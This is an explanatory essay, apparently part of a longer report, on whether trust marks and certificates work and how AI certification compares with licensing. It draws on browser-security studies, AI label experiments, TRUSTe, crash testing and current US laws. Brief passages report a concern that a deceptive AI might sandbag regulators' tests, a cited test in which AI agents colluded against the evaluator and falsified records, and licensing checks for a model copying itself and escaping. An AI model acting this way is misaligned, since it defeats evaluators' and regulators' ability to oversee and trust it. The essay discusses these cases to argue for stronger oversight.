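Until 2019, Chrome showed the verified company name next to the address of a site with an extended validation certificate. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton et al., 2019) tested whether the name affected what people did. For two weeks in January 2019, the Google researchers hid it from a random 1% of Chrome users and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group included millions of browsers.

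| Behaviour on sites with extended validation | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved card details used, when Chrome offered them | 55.5% | 55.9% |
| Downloads started, per page visit | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| Security panel opened, per page visit | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. People clicked on the name, perhaps by accident because it was a large target, but they were just as willing to enter their details without it. A criminal who copied a bank's page perfectly would therefore lose little by not having the bank's name beside the address. The experiment did not test clumsier fakes, where a missing name might make someone look at the address.

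Looking at the address may not help much either. Thompson and colleagues showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com, which belongs to tinyurl.com. Only 13% identified the site correctly, and 85% said it was Google. The researchers tried seven ways of displaying the address, but none made people significantly more wary of logging in.

In another survey, 1,242 people in the United States and Britain saw a login page for PayPal or HSBC. The country code after the company's name varied, and some people saw the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. No more than 8% of any group mentioned that the code looked odd. A Canadian employer would have to spot a similar mismatch if Shortlister's operator displayed its Irish certificate in Canada.

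Chrome moved the company name into the security panel in September 2019, and Firefox planned to do the same in October, according to Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals*. Safari had dropped the name in 2018. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, concluded that the display "does not protect users as intended", though it conceded that no single study proved a better display impossible.

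### Whether people understand

A verified name can mislead even people who notice it. Thompson and colleagues describe a researcher who registered a company called "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the payments company Stripe and got a genuine extended validation certificate in that name. Another researcher did the same with a company called "Identity Verified".

The padlock was better known than the company name, but few people knew what it meant. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark showed 1,880 American Chrome users a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. Of those whose picture included a padlock, 44% mentioned it when explaining how they had judged the shop. The researchers later asked everyone what a padlock means. Only 11% chose the secure connection alone, while 59% chose it along with other promises, such as respect for privacy, and 30%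 chose only other promises.

The misunderstanding seems to have made people more trusting. Among people who mentioned the padlock, 88% of those who misread it thought the shop seemed trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it.

In September 2023, Chrome replaced the padlock with a "tune" icon, a symbol that apps often use for settings. Google said, as quoted by Zeus News, that a neutral icon would stop people from connecting the padlock with a page's trustworthiness. Google also pointed out that nearly all phishing sites use HTTPS and therefore displayed the padlock, according to Vumetric's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* (2023). Digital Transactions' *Phishing Gets Even Fishier* reports that 77.6% of phishing sites used HTTPS in the second quarter of what appears to be 2020, up from about 55% a year earlier.

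Checking a certificate's details would not help people much more. In *PhiShark2026* (2026), a dataset that compares phishing sites with honest ones, 68.0% of phishing scans outside free hosting services found a certificate from Let's Encrypt, but so did 38.3% of scans of honest sites. Avoiding Let's Encrypt would therefore mean avoiding more than a third of the honest sites. Phishing sites are also more likely to have short-lived certificates, with 92.8% of their certificates lasting 91 days or less. This difference will disappear by 2029, when all new certificates will have to be that short. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (2026), a study of Danish addresses, notes that no single certificate feature reliably separates phishing sites from honest ones.

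### Whether people act

In the padlock survey, 74% of people who saw the padlock said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50% of those who saw no icon. This effect looks much bigger than the one Thompson and colleagues found for the company name, but respondents were asked to judge the shop's security, which draws attention to the padlock, and they weren't spending real money. The effect is also hardly reassuring, because the padlock didn't show whether the shop would deliver.

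Thompson and colleagues recommend interrupting people with a warning when something is wrong. They cite earlier work in which redesigned full-page warnings led more people to turn back. A warning does not depend on people noticing a missing symbol.

### Experiments with AI labels

Certification labels for AI have had mixed results. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to let an adviser invest any part of it. Each of four groups got a different adviser: a human, an AI with no certificate, an AI with a certificate from TÜV (a testing organisation Germans know from car inspections), or an AI that had supposedly been mathematically proved to work correctly.

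| AI adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| TÜV certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| Mathematical proof | 3.04 | €56,020 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The proof did make people feel they understood the adviser better, although it gave little information about how the adviser worked. The description of the TÜV certificate included a caveat that it did not guarantee correct functioning, which may have weakened the certificate's effect. Learning later whether the investment had succeeded or failed affected people's trust much more.

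*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer et al., 2024) found that seals generally made no difference, except among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants understood seals for mathematical verification least but wanted them most. By contrast, *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found in a survey of 302 people in Switzerland that labels increased trust and willingness to use AI, particularly for high-stakes decisions. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) discusses the possibility that such results conflict because labels help most when people are undecided about a system.

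More trust is good only if the system deserves it. A certificate is meant to help people tell a good AI system from a bad one, and none of these three experiments tested whether a label does that.

Labels can also change opinions without changing decisions. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it, but these users were about as sure they were in the right, and about as willing to apologise, as users who saw no banner. The results do not rule out a small benefit, since the 95% confidence intervals extend to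 about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Disclosure can reduce trust in the party that makes it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less, whether or not the disclosure was compulsory. It also describes research on news articles with detailed notes about AI use. Readers said they preferred detail, and the notes led them to check sources more often, but also reduced their trust and their subscriptions. Shortlister's certificate states that nobody tested the system by age, ethnicity or disability. Some employers might prefer a competitor with a plain badge that doesn't list what was left untested.

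### Who gains most from a seal

In the 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which charged up to $7,999 a year. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) investigated whether sites with the seal deserved more trust. The data came from a company called SiteAdvisor. Its software gave each web form a different e-mail address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

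Of about half a million popular sites, 924 had a TRUSTe seal. SiteAdvisor rated 50 of those (5.4%) as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail more of SiteAdvisor's tests.

Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that an offer mainly attracts those whom the seller would rather avoid. Suppose that 100 online shops can buy a seal for $8,000 a year from an issuer that checks almost nothing:

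| Shops | Extra sales from the seal | Profit per sale | Gain before the fee | Do they buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 well-known honest shops | 100 | $20 | $2,000 | No |
| 10 unknown honest shops | 1,000 | $20 | $20,000 | Yes |
| 10 unknown dishonest shops | 1,000 | $40 | $40,000 | Yes |

Customers already trust the well-known shops, so a seal adds little for them. The dishonest shops gain most because they need the trust and save money by sending shoddy goods. Half of the shops with a seal are therefore dishonest, compared with a tenth of all shops. If the fee rose to $30,000, only the dishonest shops would still buy the seal.

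Better checks do help. If the issuer keeps the $8,000 from applicants it rejects and catches a share q of dishonest shops, applying pays off for a dishonest shop only if

(1 − q) × $40,000 > $8,000,

so a check that catches more than 80% of them makes applying a losing bet. But the issuer-pays problem applied here too, as Edelman (2006) pointed out. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required a single member to change anything as a result. Dyson, who now supports the .agent registry, co-founded TRUSTe and later said it lacked the "moral courage" to criticise violations.

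TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes rated sites too harshly. The two did measure different things, since a site could keep its privacy promises and still send hundreds of e-mails. But visitors who saw the seal probably did not make that distinction, just as they did not with the padlock.

BBBOnLine, which issued a rival seal, examined applicants more closely, and only 3 of its 287 sites (1%) were untrustworthy. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because an issuer that picked 287 sites at random would do as well about 7% of the time. BBBOnLine was also slow, and had issued only 631 certificates when it closed the scheme to new applicants.

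An AI certificate could attract the wrong applicants in the same way. A famous developer hardly needs one, but an unknown company selling a poor AI hiring system would gain a lot from displaying a symbol. Printing the test results on the certificate makes it less attractive to that company, but only if buyers read them.

### Ratings that changed the product

Car safety ratings have worked much better. Euro NCAP, a programme backed by European governments and motoring organisations, published its first crash-test results in 1997. Carmakers complained that its standards were too severe for any car to earn four stars. Volvo's S40 earned four within months, and in 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five.

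Euro NCAP could buy a car from a dealer, crash it and publish a bad result, so makers of dangerous cars could not avoid testing by not applying. Its star ratings let buyers compare similar cars, and the crash tests showed engineers which parts to strengthen. A carmaker that expected bad publicity had a reason to improve the design even if most buyers never looked up a rating.

Carmakers also designed for the test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, began crashing cars so that only the front corner on the driver's side hit a barrier. Carmakers strengthened that side. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did equally well. The institute then added a passenger-side test.

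Food labels also changed products. After the United States began requiring labels to list trans fat in 2006, many producers removed it from their recipes. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) is more critical of American nutrition labels, because public enforcement has been weak and remedies for false labels are hard to get. Both can be true, because a producer can respond to a labeling requirement by changing its recipe or by falsifying the figures on the label.

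An AI tester could copy Euro NCAP by subscribing to Shortlister as an ordinary customer, running the same applications through it and its competitors, and publishing every result. The operator would not have to apply for a certificate, though its terms of service might forbid such tests. Without access to the weights, the tester could not tie the results to an exact version.

### A mark for people and a credential for buyers

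Professional buyers are better placed than the public to check what a trust mark means. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) predicts that audit credentials will help developers win contracts from governments and regulated industries. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) likewise describes audits as a way for buyers to check a seller's claims. These arguments are about what buyers could do and don't measure what they have done. Still, a hospital's purchasing department can spend a day examining a certificate, ask the issuer for the test file and write the promised results into a contract, while a patient glancing at a badge can do none of this.

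Even experts do not always read carefully. Professional investors bought the mortgage securities that rating agencies had overrated, often because their rules required only a top rating. A purchasing rule that requires only that a system have a certificate would make the certificate a mere badge again. The rule should instead specify the required results, such as a minimum disparity ratio for applicants like the buyer's own, so that software can check the certificate for them and reject a system that falls short.

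*Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026) lists the effect of independent certification on people's use of generative AI as an open question. Until there is better evidence, Shortlister's page should not show job applicants a "certified" badge, because many would take it to mean that the system is fair to everyone. A sentence stating who tested the system, what they tested it for, and how to challenge a rejection would be more useful to them.

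## Certification or licensing

At the US Senate hearing in May 2023 where Sam Altman proposed licences for powerful AI, senators also discussed something close to an AI certificate. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether independent laboratories should give AI systems scorecards or the equivalent of nutrition labels. Altman called this "a great idea" and said companies should publish their own test results too. Blumenthal had in mind the US government's accuracy test for face recognition software, which compares products without deciding who may sell them.

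Altman also wanted developers to be licensed. The agency issuing the licences would set safety standards, require independent audits and revoke the licences of developers that broke the rules. One of its tests would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Altman thought a licensing threshold based on the computation used in training would be easiest, but preferred one based on abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Small companies, researchers and open-source projects would face lighter rules. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked how such a scheme could work, Altman said it was meant for more powerful future systems, not the models of 2023.

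The other two witnesses disagreed about the agency. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur, wanted a safety review before any company released a system to about 100 million people, and a regulator that could recall it afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM saw no need for a new agency. She preferred rules for risky uses, with compulsory impact assessments, though she conceded that some tools might need a licence.

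Several replies soon followed. Susarla, a researcher on social media and AI, argued in The Conversation that the government should license auditors instead of AI companies and strengthen disclosure rules. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), accepted the standards and agency Altman had proposed but rejected the licence. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* suggested waiting a year or two.

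These replies and later ones contain most of the case for certificates over licences. It rests on five claims: that licences keep out small and open developers, that nobody can license models already in circulation, that an agency would be slow or captured by the industry it regulates, that the main problem is people's lack of information, and that informed buyers would discipline developers.

### Small and open developers

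Buckley and colleagues keep the 2023 proposal's warning that compulsory licences would mainly hold back smaller developers. They count open-source developers among the main innovators in accountable AI, and point out that the EU's AI Act exempts some academic research but not open-source work in general. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) also warns that strict licensing would concentrate power.

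Wheeler bases the same argument on experience at the FCC, which oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Broadcasters accepted duties to the public in return for their licences. Over time they got many of these duties weakened or removed, but kept their protection from competitors.

Radio is an imperfect precedent because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so one broadcaster's licence excludes another. An AI agency could approve every model that met its standard. Incumbents would therefore gain less, though they could still pay for an application more easily than newcomers could.

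The likely cost of an application is unclear. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, cite a median cost of $985 million to bring a new drug to market in the United States. That figure includes research and development, so it greatly overstates the cost of approval alone. They also cite mixed evidence on occupational licensing. A 2015 White House report found that licensing reduced employment in the licensed occupations, but other studies found that it improved the quality of some health care.

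Defenders of licensing answer that the rules can exempt everyone below a high threshold. A company that can afford one of the largest training runs can also afford an application. But the threshold is hard to keep in the right place. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a dangerous ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, and a fixed threshold would miss it. Altman expected the agency to adjust the threshold for this reason, but each reduction would bring in smaller developers, and the original objection would apply to them.

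In 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed licences for technology companies with many users and high sales. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a threshold based on size can miss a company just as it introduces something important.

### Models already in circulation

Wheeler expects licensing to produce "pirate AI". The FCC once shut down an illegal radio station that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. An unlicensed AI developer could start with a free model and modify it on a similar laptop. Guha and colleagues add that foreign developers could serve American customers without a licence, and that governments already struggle to control software exports.

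Smith (2024), an analyst at the research organisation RAND, argues in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that a government can act before a model exists. Smith describes separate licences for the data centre, training and deployment. Microsoft might need a licence for a large data centre, and OpenAI would then need one to train a model there and another to release it. Inspectors can find a building with thousands of specialised chips more easily than a single laptop.

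Approval could follow the process by which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft:

1. Before a very large training run, the developer describes the model, predicts its abilities and shows that its security is adequate. The regulator then decides whether to authorise the training.
2. During training, the regulator sets the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
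3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator verifies the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator states how the developer may deploy it and what monitoring must continue.

This process could stop the next dangerous model before its weights spread, but neither it nor a certificate could recall models that people have already downloaded. Wheeler's objection therefore shows a limit of licensing but is not a reason to prefer certification. The FCC still licenses radio stations despite pirate stations, but a pirate station reaches only one neighbourhood, while people can copy a model any number of times.

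### Capture and delay

At the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley said that companies usually end up controlling the agencies that are supposed to watch them. Susarla saw the same danger. Marcus, who supported an agency, feared rules that did little except burden small companies. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, predicted that companies' scientists would "run circles around" an agency without enough money and expertise.

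An agency can also be slow without being captured. Guha and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 2.8 years to review a drug application between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, but researchers suggested that the FDA had saved time partly by accepting weaker evidence. A developer that updated its model weekly would change it more than 40 times during a review of that length.

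The FDA has dealt with a similar problem in medical devices. It had approved more than 500 devices that use AI by October 2022, and it has explored letting manufacturers describe future changes in their first application so they don't have to reapply for each one. This approach suits a program that looks for tumours in scans, but it is harder to apply to a general chatbot because neither the developer nor the agency can list everything people will use it for.

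Smith accepts that licensing would need technical staff, computing resources and an unusually fast regulator. The US Department of Commerce and the Department of Energy both have some relevant expertise, but Smith thinks neither is perfectly suited to the job.

Companies can influence private issuers too, as happened with credit rating agencies. A lenient issuer and a captured licensing agency can both approve a bad model, but only the licensing agency can also stop a competitor from selling a model without its approval.

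The FAA's handling of the Boeing 737 MAX shows both the danger and the value of an agency's power. The FAA let Boeing do much of the certification work itself, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The agency then grounded the aircraft in the United States for 20 months. The issuer of a voluntary certificate could only have withdrawn it and hoped that airlines would stop flying the plane.

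### Whether information is enough

Guha and colleagues want policymakers to begin by learning more about the harm AI does, for example by requiring reports of serious incidents, and to improve oversight of outside auditors. Marcus also called for much greater transparency about models and their training data. If the main problem is a lack of information, a certificate can reduce it without banning anything.

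Certification works if somebody has the relevant information and can disclose it. But Smith describes the science of AI evaluation as in its infancy, and even leading developers discover new abilities and faults in their models after release. In such cases, an honest certifier would have to say that nobody knows. The developer could still sell the model under a voluntary scheme, leaving the public to bear the risk, whereas a licensing requirement would make it wait until it had better evidence. Marcus wanted developers to make a "safety case" showing that the benefits of a new system outweighed its harms.

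However, an agency can't learn more from a poor test than an issuer can. Understanding AI warned in 2023 that a system good at deception might trick regulators into approving it by appearing less capable than it is. Depp's *Certified Uncertain* describes an OpenAI test in which tens of thousands of AI agents were told to work alone. Some found one another, organised against the evaluator and learned to falsify parts of the record. Depp concludes that AI needs continuous checks instead of a licence. A government could require both, and Smith's proposal includes monitoring after release.

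A licence can also depend on security precautions, which inspectors can check without predicting how the model will behave. Smith would require developers to control who has access to a model, guard against disloyal employees and protect the weights inside the hardware. These precautions would not make a model safe to use, but they would make it harder to steal, including during training, when there are no customers yet to ask for a certificate.

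### People who never chose the product

Buckley and colleagues expect informed customers and investors to influence developers, perhaps more effectively than extensive regulation would. People could avoid AI products with poor results and ask their pension funds to avoid the companies that make them. Buckley and colleagues cite the example of anti-lock brakes. Carmakers themselves brought the brakes to crash-test programmes because they wanted credit for them, and regulators later made the brakes compulsory.

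The safeguards in an AI model may mainly protect strangers, whereas better brakes protect the driver who pays for them. Suppose two coding assistants are equally useful. One has safeguards that prevent it from helping to make a biological weapon, which add $2 a year to the price for each of its million customers. The other has no such safeguards, and each year there is a one in 10,000 chance that somebody uses it to cause $50 billion of harm.

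The expected harm is $50 billion ÷ 10,000 = $5 million a year, so spending $2 million to prevent it is worthwhile. But if the harm would fall evenly on 340 million people, each person's share is only about 1.5 cents a year. A customer who fully understands both certificates but considers only personal costs will save the $2. More information does not change this, and it could even help the criminal by showing which assistant to use.

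Many customers are less selfish than this, and investors may object to a company that puts the public at risk. Buckley and colleagues cite evidence that shareholders increasingly worry about how companies use AI, but this doesn't show that models have become safer. Investors also have little influence over a developer owned by its founder or a government.

The law can make buyers care about the people an AI system affects. Job applicants don't choose Shortlister, but in many countries those it rejects can sue the employer for discrimination. The employer therefore has its own reason to look for a system with a good disparity ratio, and a certificate helps it find one. Wheeler notes that fraud and discrimination are illegal whether or not somebody uses AI to commit them, and would add standards for the effects of all AI systems, including those too small to need a licence.

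Liability works less well for a catastrophe. A developer worth $10 billion that caused $500 billion of damage could pay for at most 2% of it. The victims might also be unable to prove which model helped the attacker. Smith therefore favours rules that apply before release, since liability begins only after somebody is harmed.

Harm to outsiders does not always justify a licence, because a government could instead ban a dangerous use, tax it, or set a standard and punish developers that violate it. Prior approval has a clear advantage over these methods when the harm would be too large to compensate or impossible to reverse, as with a pandemic. By contrast, a mistaken rejection by Shortlister is serious for the applicant, but a court can order compensation.

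### Developers that decline a certificate

Buckley and colleagues expect "rogue organizations" to stand out because they disclose little or get poor results. Economic theory supports this expectation in the simplest case. Suppose ten AI systems have quality scores of 10, 20 and so on up to 100. Certificates are free, and buyers assume that any uncertified system is as good as the average uncertified system.

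If no system has a certificate, the average score is 55, so sellers of systems that score 60 or more gain by disclosing their scores. The remaining systems average 30, so sellers of those scoring 40 and 50 then disclose too. The seller of the system scoring 30 discloses next, then the seller of the one scoring 20. Only the worst system remains uncertified, and buyers can infer its quality from the lack of a certificate.

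This process stops early if certificates are expensive. If a certificate costs a developer as much as losing 20 points of quality, the five worst systems stay uncertified. Their average score is 30, so the best of them, which scores 50, would gain nothing by paying for a certificate. Buyers then could not tell the system that scores 50 from the one that scores 10.

It also fails if buyers don't notice a missing certificate, just as most Chrome users didn't notice a missing company name. If the score measures danger to strangers, buyers may notice that it's missing and still not care. The developers whose models most need examination could then have the least reason to apply.

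A developer might use a powerful model only for its own research, so no customer could refuse it for lack of a certificate. Guha and colleagues report that this is one reason some people want to license development as well as release. Even if development required a license, a regulator might find it hard to discover that a developer was using an unapproved model internally.

A developer can also leave a voluntary scheme after joining it. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to release models that showed a potential for catastrophic misuse, and compared its policy to testing cars and aircraft before sale. Guha and colleagues thought such a policy could easily become the basis of a licence with compulsory audits. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November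 2026). Under a licence, the regulator would have made that decision.

Supporters of certificates can reply that app stores, cloud providers and large purchasers might refuse uncertified models on everyone's behalf, as browsers do with uncertified websites. But if enough of them did, few developers could go without a certificate, and certification would be mandatory in practice.

### When a certificate becomes a licence

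It is more useful to classify a document by whether a developer may lawfully operate without it, and whether somebody else can refuse to grant it, than by its name. Guha and colleagues mention that American pesticide makers must "register" their products, but this registration is a licence, because the government first evaluates each product and weighs its costs against its benefits.

If an insurer covers Shortlister only if it has a certificate, the certificate is not a licence, because the operator can look for another insurer or bear the risk itself. It becomes a licence in effect if the law makes insurance compulsory and every insurer demands the same certificate. The operator would then need the issuer's permission to stay in business, although no legislature had decided to give the issuer that power. The liability protection that Ball proposes for certified developers would not create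 a licence, since an uncertified developer could still operate and defend itself in court.

A government might instead require a certificate for public contracts. An uncertified developer would lose those contracts but could still sell to everyone else. This is a normal condition for a large customer to set when buying an ordinary AI office assistant. But if only police forces or prisons buy a product, losing public contracts means losing the whole market. Its developer should therefore be able to appeal against a refused certificate, as it could against a refused licence.

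If the law forbids selling a system without an issuer's certificate, the certificate is a licence, even if the issuer is a private company. Wheeler gives the example of Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet government standards and carried an FCC seal because it gave off a weak radio signal. If a toy may not go on sale until somebody has approved it, the approval works as a licence, though Wheeler presents it as an alternative to licensing. This licence places little burden on manufacturers, because the standard covers only a measurable radio signal and any manufacturer that meets it can sell as many toys as it likes. Compliance with an AI safety standard would be much harder to measure.

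A law can also impose duties without requiring a licence. Under the EU's AI Act, Shortlister's operator will face punishment if it signs a false declaration about the system, but it won't need permission to sell it.

### Where current laws and proposals stand

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are closer to disclosure than to licensing. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). From 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act will require frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. New York has already opened registration for them.

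Neither law makes a developer wait for official approval of a model, and neither creates an AI certificate, since each developer describes its own precautions. Illinois will go further and require independent audits. The incentives are also modest. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers, though bad publicity may cost more.

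*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national register of frontier models that would begin as a disclosure requirement but could be strengthened later. Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly first suggested it in July 2023. Developers would report confidentially to the government and would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard, as in McKernon and colleagues' registry. They would also have to disclose the sources of their training data, which that registry does not require. Hadfield wrote that the United States had no registration regime specifically for AI, but that was before New York opened its own.

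The most original part of the proposal is a penalty for businesses that buy access to an unregistered model, similar to the penalty an employer can face for hiring somebody who has no right to work. The buyer's software might check the register every time it used the model, much as a browser checks a website's certificate, except that the law would require the buyer to make the check. Foreign developers would also have to register to sell to American businesses.

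Hadfield calls registration a possible "off-switch" because the government could suspend it after discovering a serious danger, and businesses would then have to stop using the model. At first, registration would be almost automatic. Once the government could suspend it on safety grounds, it would amount to a licence that every developer receives on request but can lose. This avoids a long wait before release, but it can't prevent harm that happens before anyone notices the danger. Suspension would also do little to stop private use by people who had already downloaded the model.

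| Arrangement | May a developer lawfully do without it? | Can anyone stop the model? | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate that an insurer demands | Yes, unless the law requires insurance | The insurer can only refuse cover | Certificate |
| Certificate for public contracts | Yes, but it loses those contracts | Public purchasers can refuse to buy | Certificate, except where they are the only buyers |
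| SB 53 | No, if the law covers it | Nobody has to approve it before release | Compulsory disclosure |
| RAISE Act | No, if the law covers it | Nobody has to approve it before release | Compulsory disclosure and registration |
| Hadfield's register | No, for frontier models | The government can, by suspending registration | Registration that can work as a licence |
| Certificate that the law requires for sale | No | The issuer can, before release | Licence |

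### Approval for a few models, certificates for the rest

A government can use different methods for different systems. The case for approval is strongest for a few models that could do enormous harm to outsiders, and the case for certificates for the many systems whose buyers want to compare them. Smith discusses licences only for frontier models. Altman also proposed a mixed scheme at the hearing, with a licence above a threshold and published test results more generally.

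The hard part is deciding which models need approval, because a regulator can't know how dangerous a model is until somebody has tested it. Registration could help by requiring all developers above a fairly low computation threshold to report their models and run a few quick tests. The regulator would then examine only the models with worrying results.

Suppose developers register 205 models in a year, of which five are dangerous. The quick tests flag four of the dangerous models and 20 of the 200 harmless ones. The regulator then has to examine 24 models instead of 205, which makes thorough work much more feasible, but the tests miss one dangerous model. Stricter tests might catch it but would also raise more false alarms. A developer would also have a strong motive to keep its model just below the threshold for a full examination, so the regulator would need the power to order one for any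 model it had reason to suspect.

Approval and certification can also cover different parts of the same product. A regulator might approve the open-weight model underneath Shortlister because the model gives no useful help with weapons. That approval would not show whether Shortlister treats men and women equally, so an employer would still need a certificate with the results of a hiring test.

Letting private issuers do the regulator's testing could save public money and give the regulator access to skilled people it couldn't hire itself. It would also make the issuer-pays problem more serious, because a lenient issuer could let a dangerous model onto the market. A regulator that relied on private tests would have to assign the issuers itself and repeat some of their work.

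Voluntary certificates could come first and help the government learn which tests to write into law. If systems that did well on a test later caused as many incidents as those that did badly, the government would know not to base a licence on that test. Certificates could begin with hiring tools and office assistants, which fail often enough to study. Waiting for such evidence before requiring approval is hard to justify for a model that might help start a pandemic, because the evidence would come too late.
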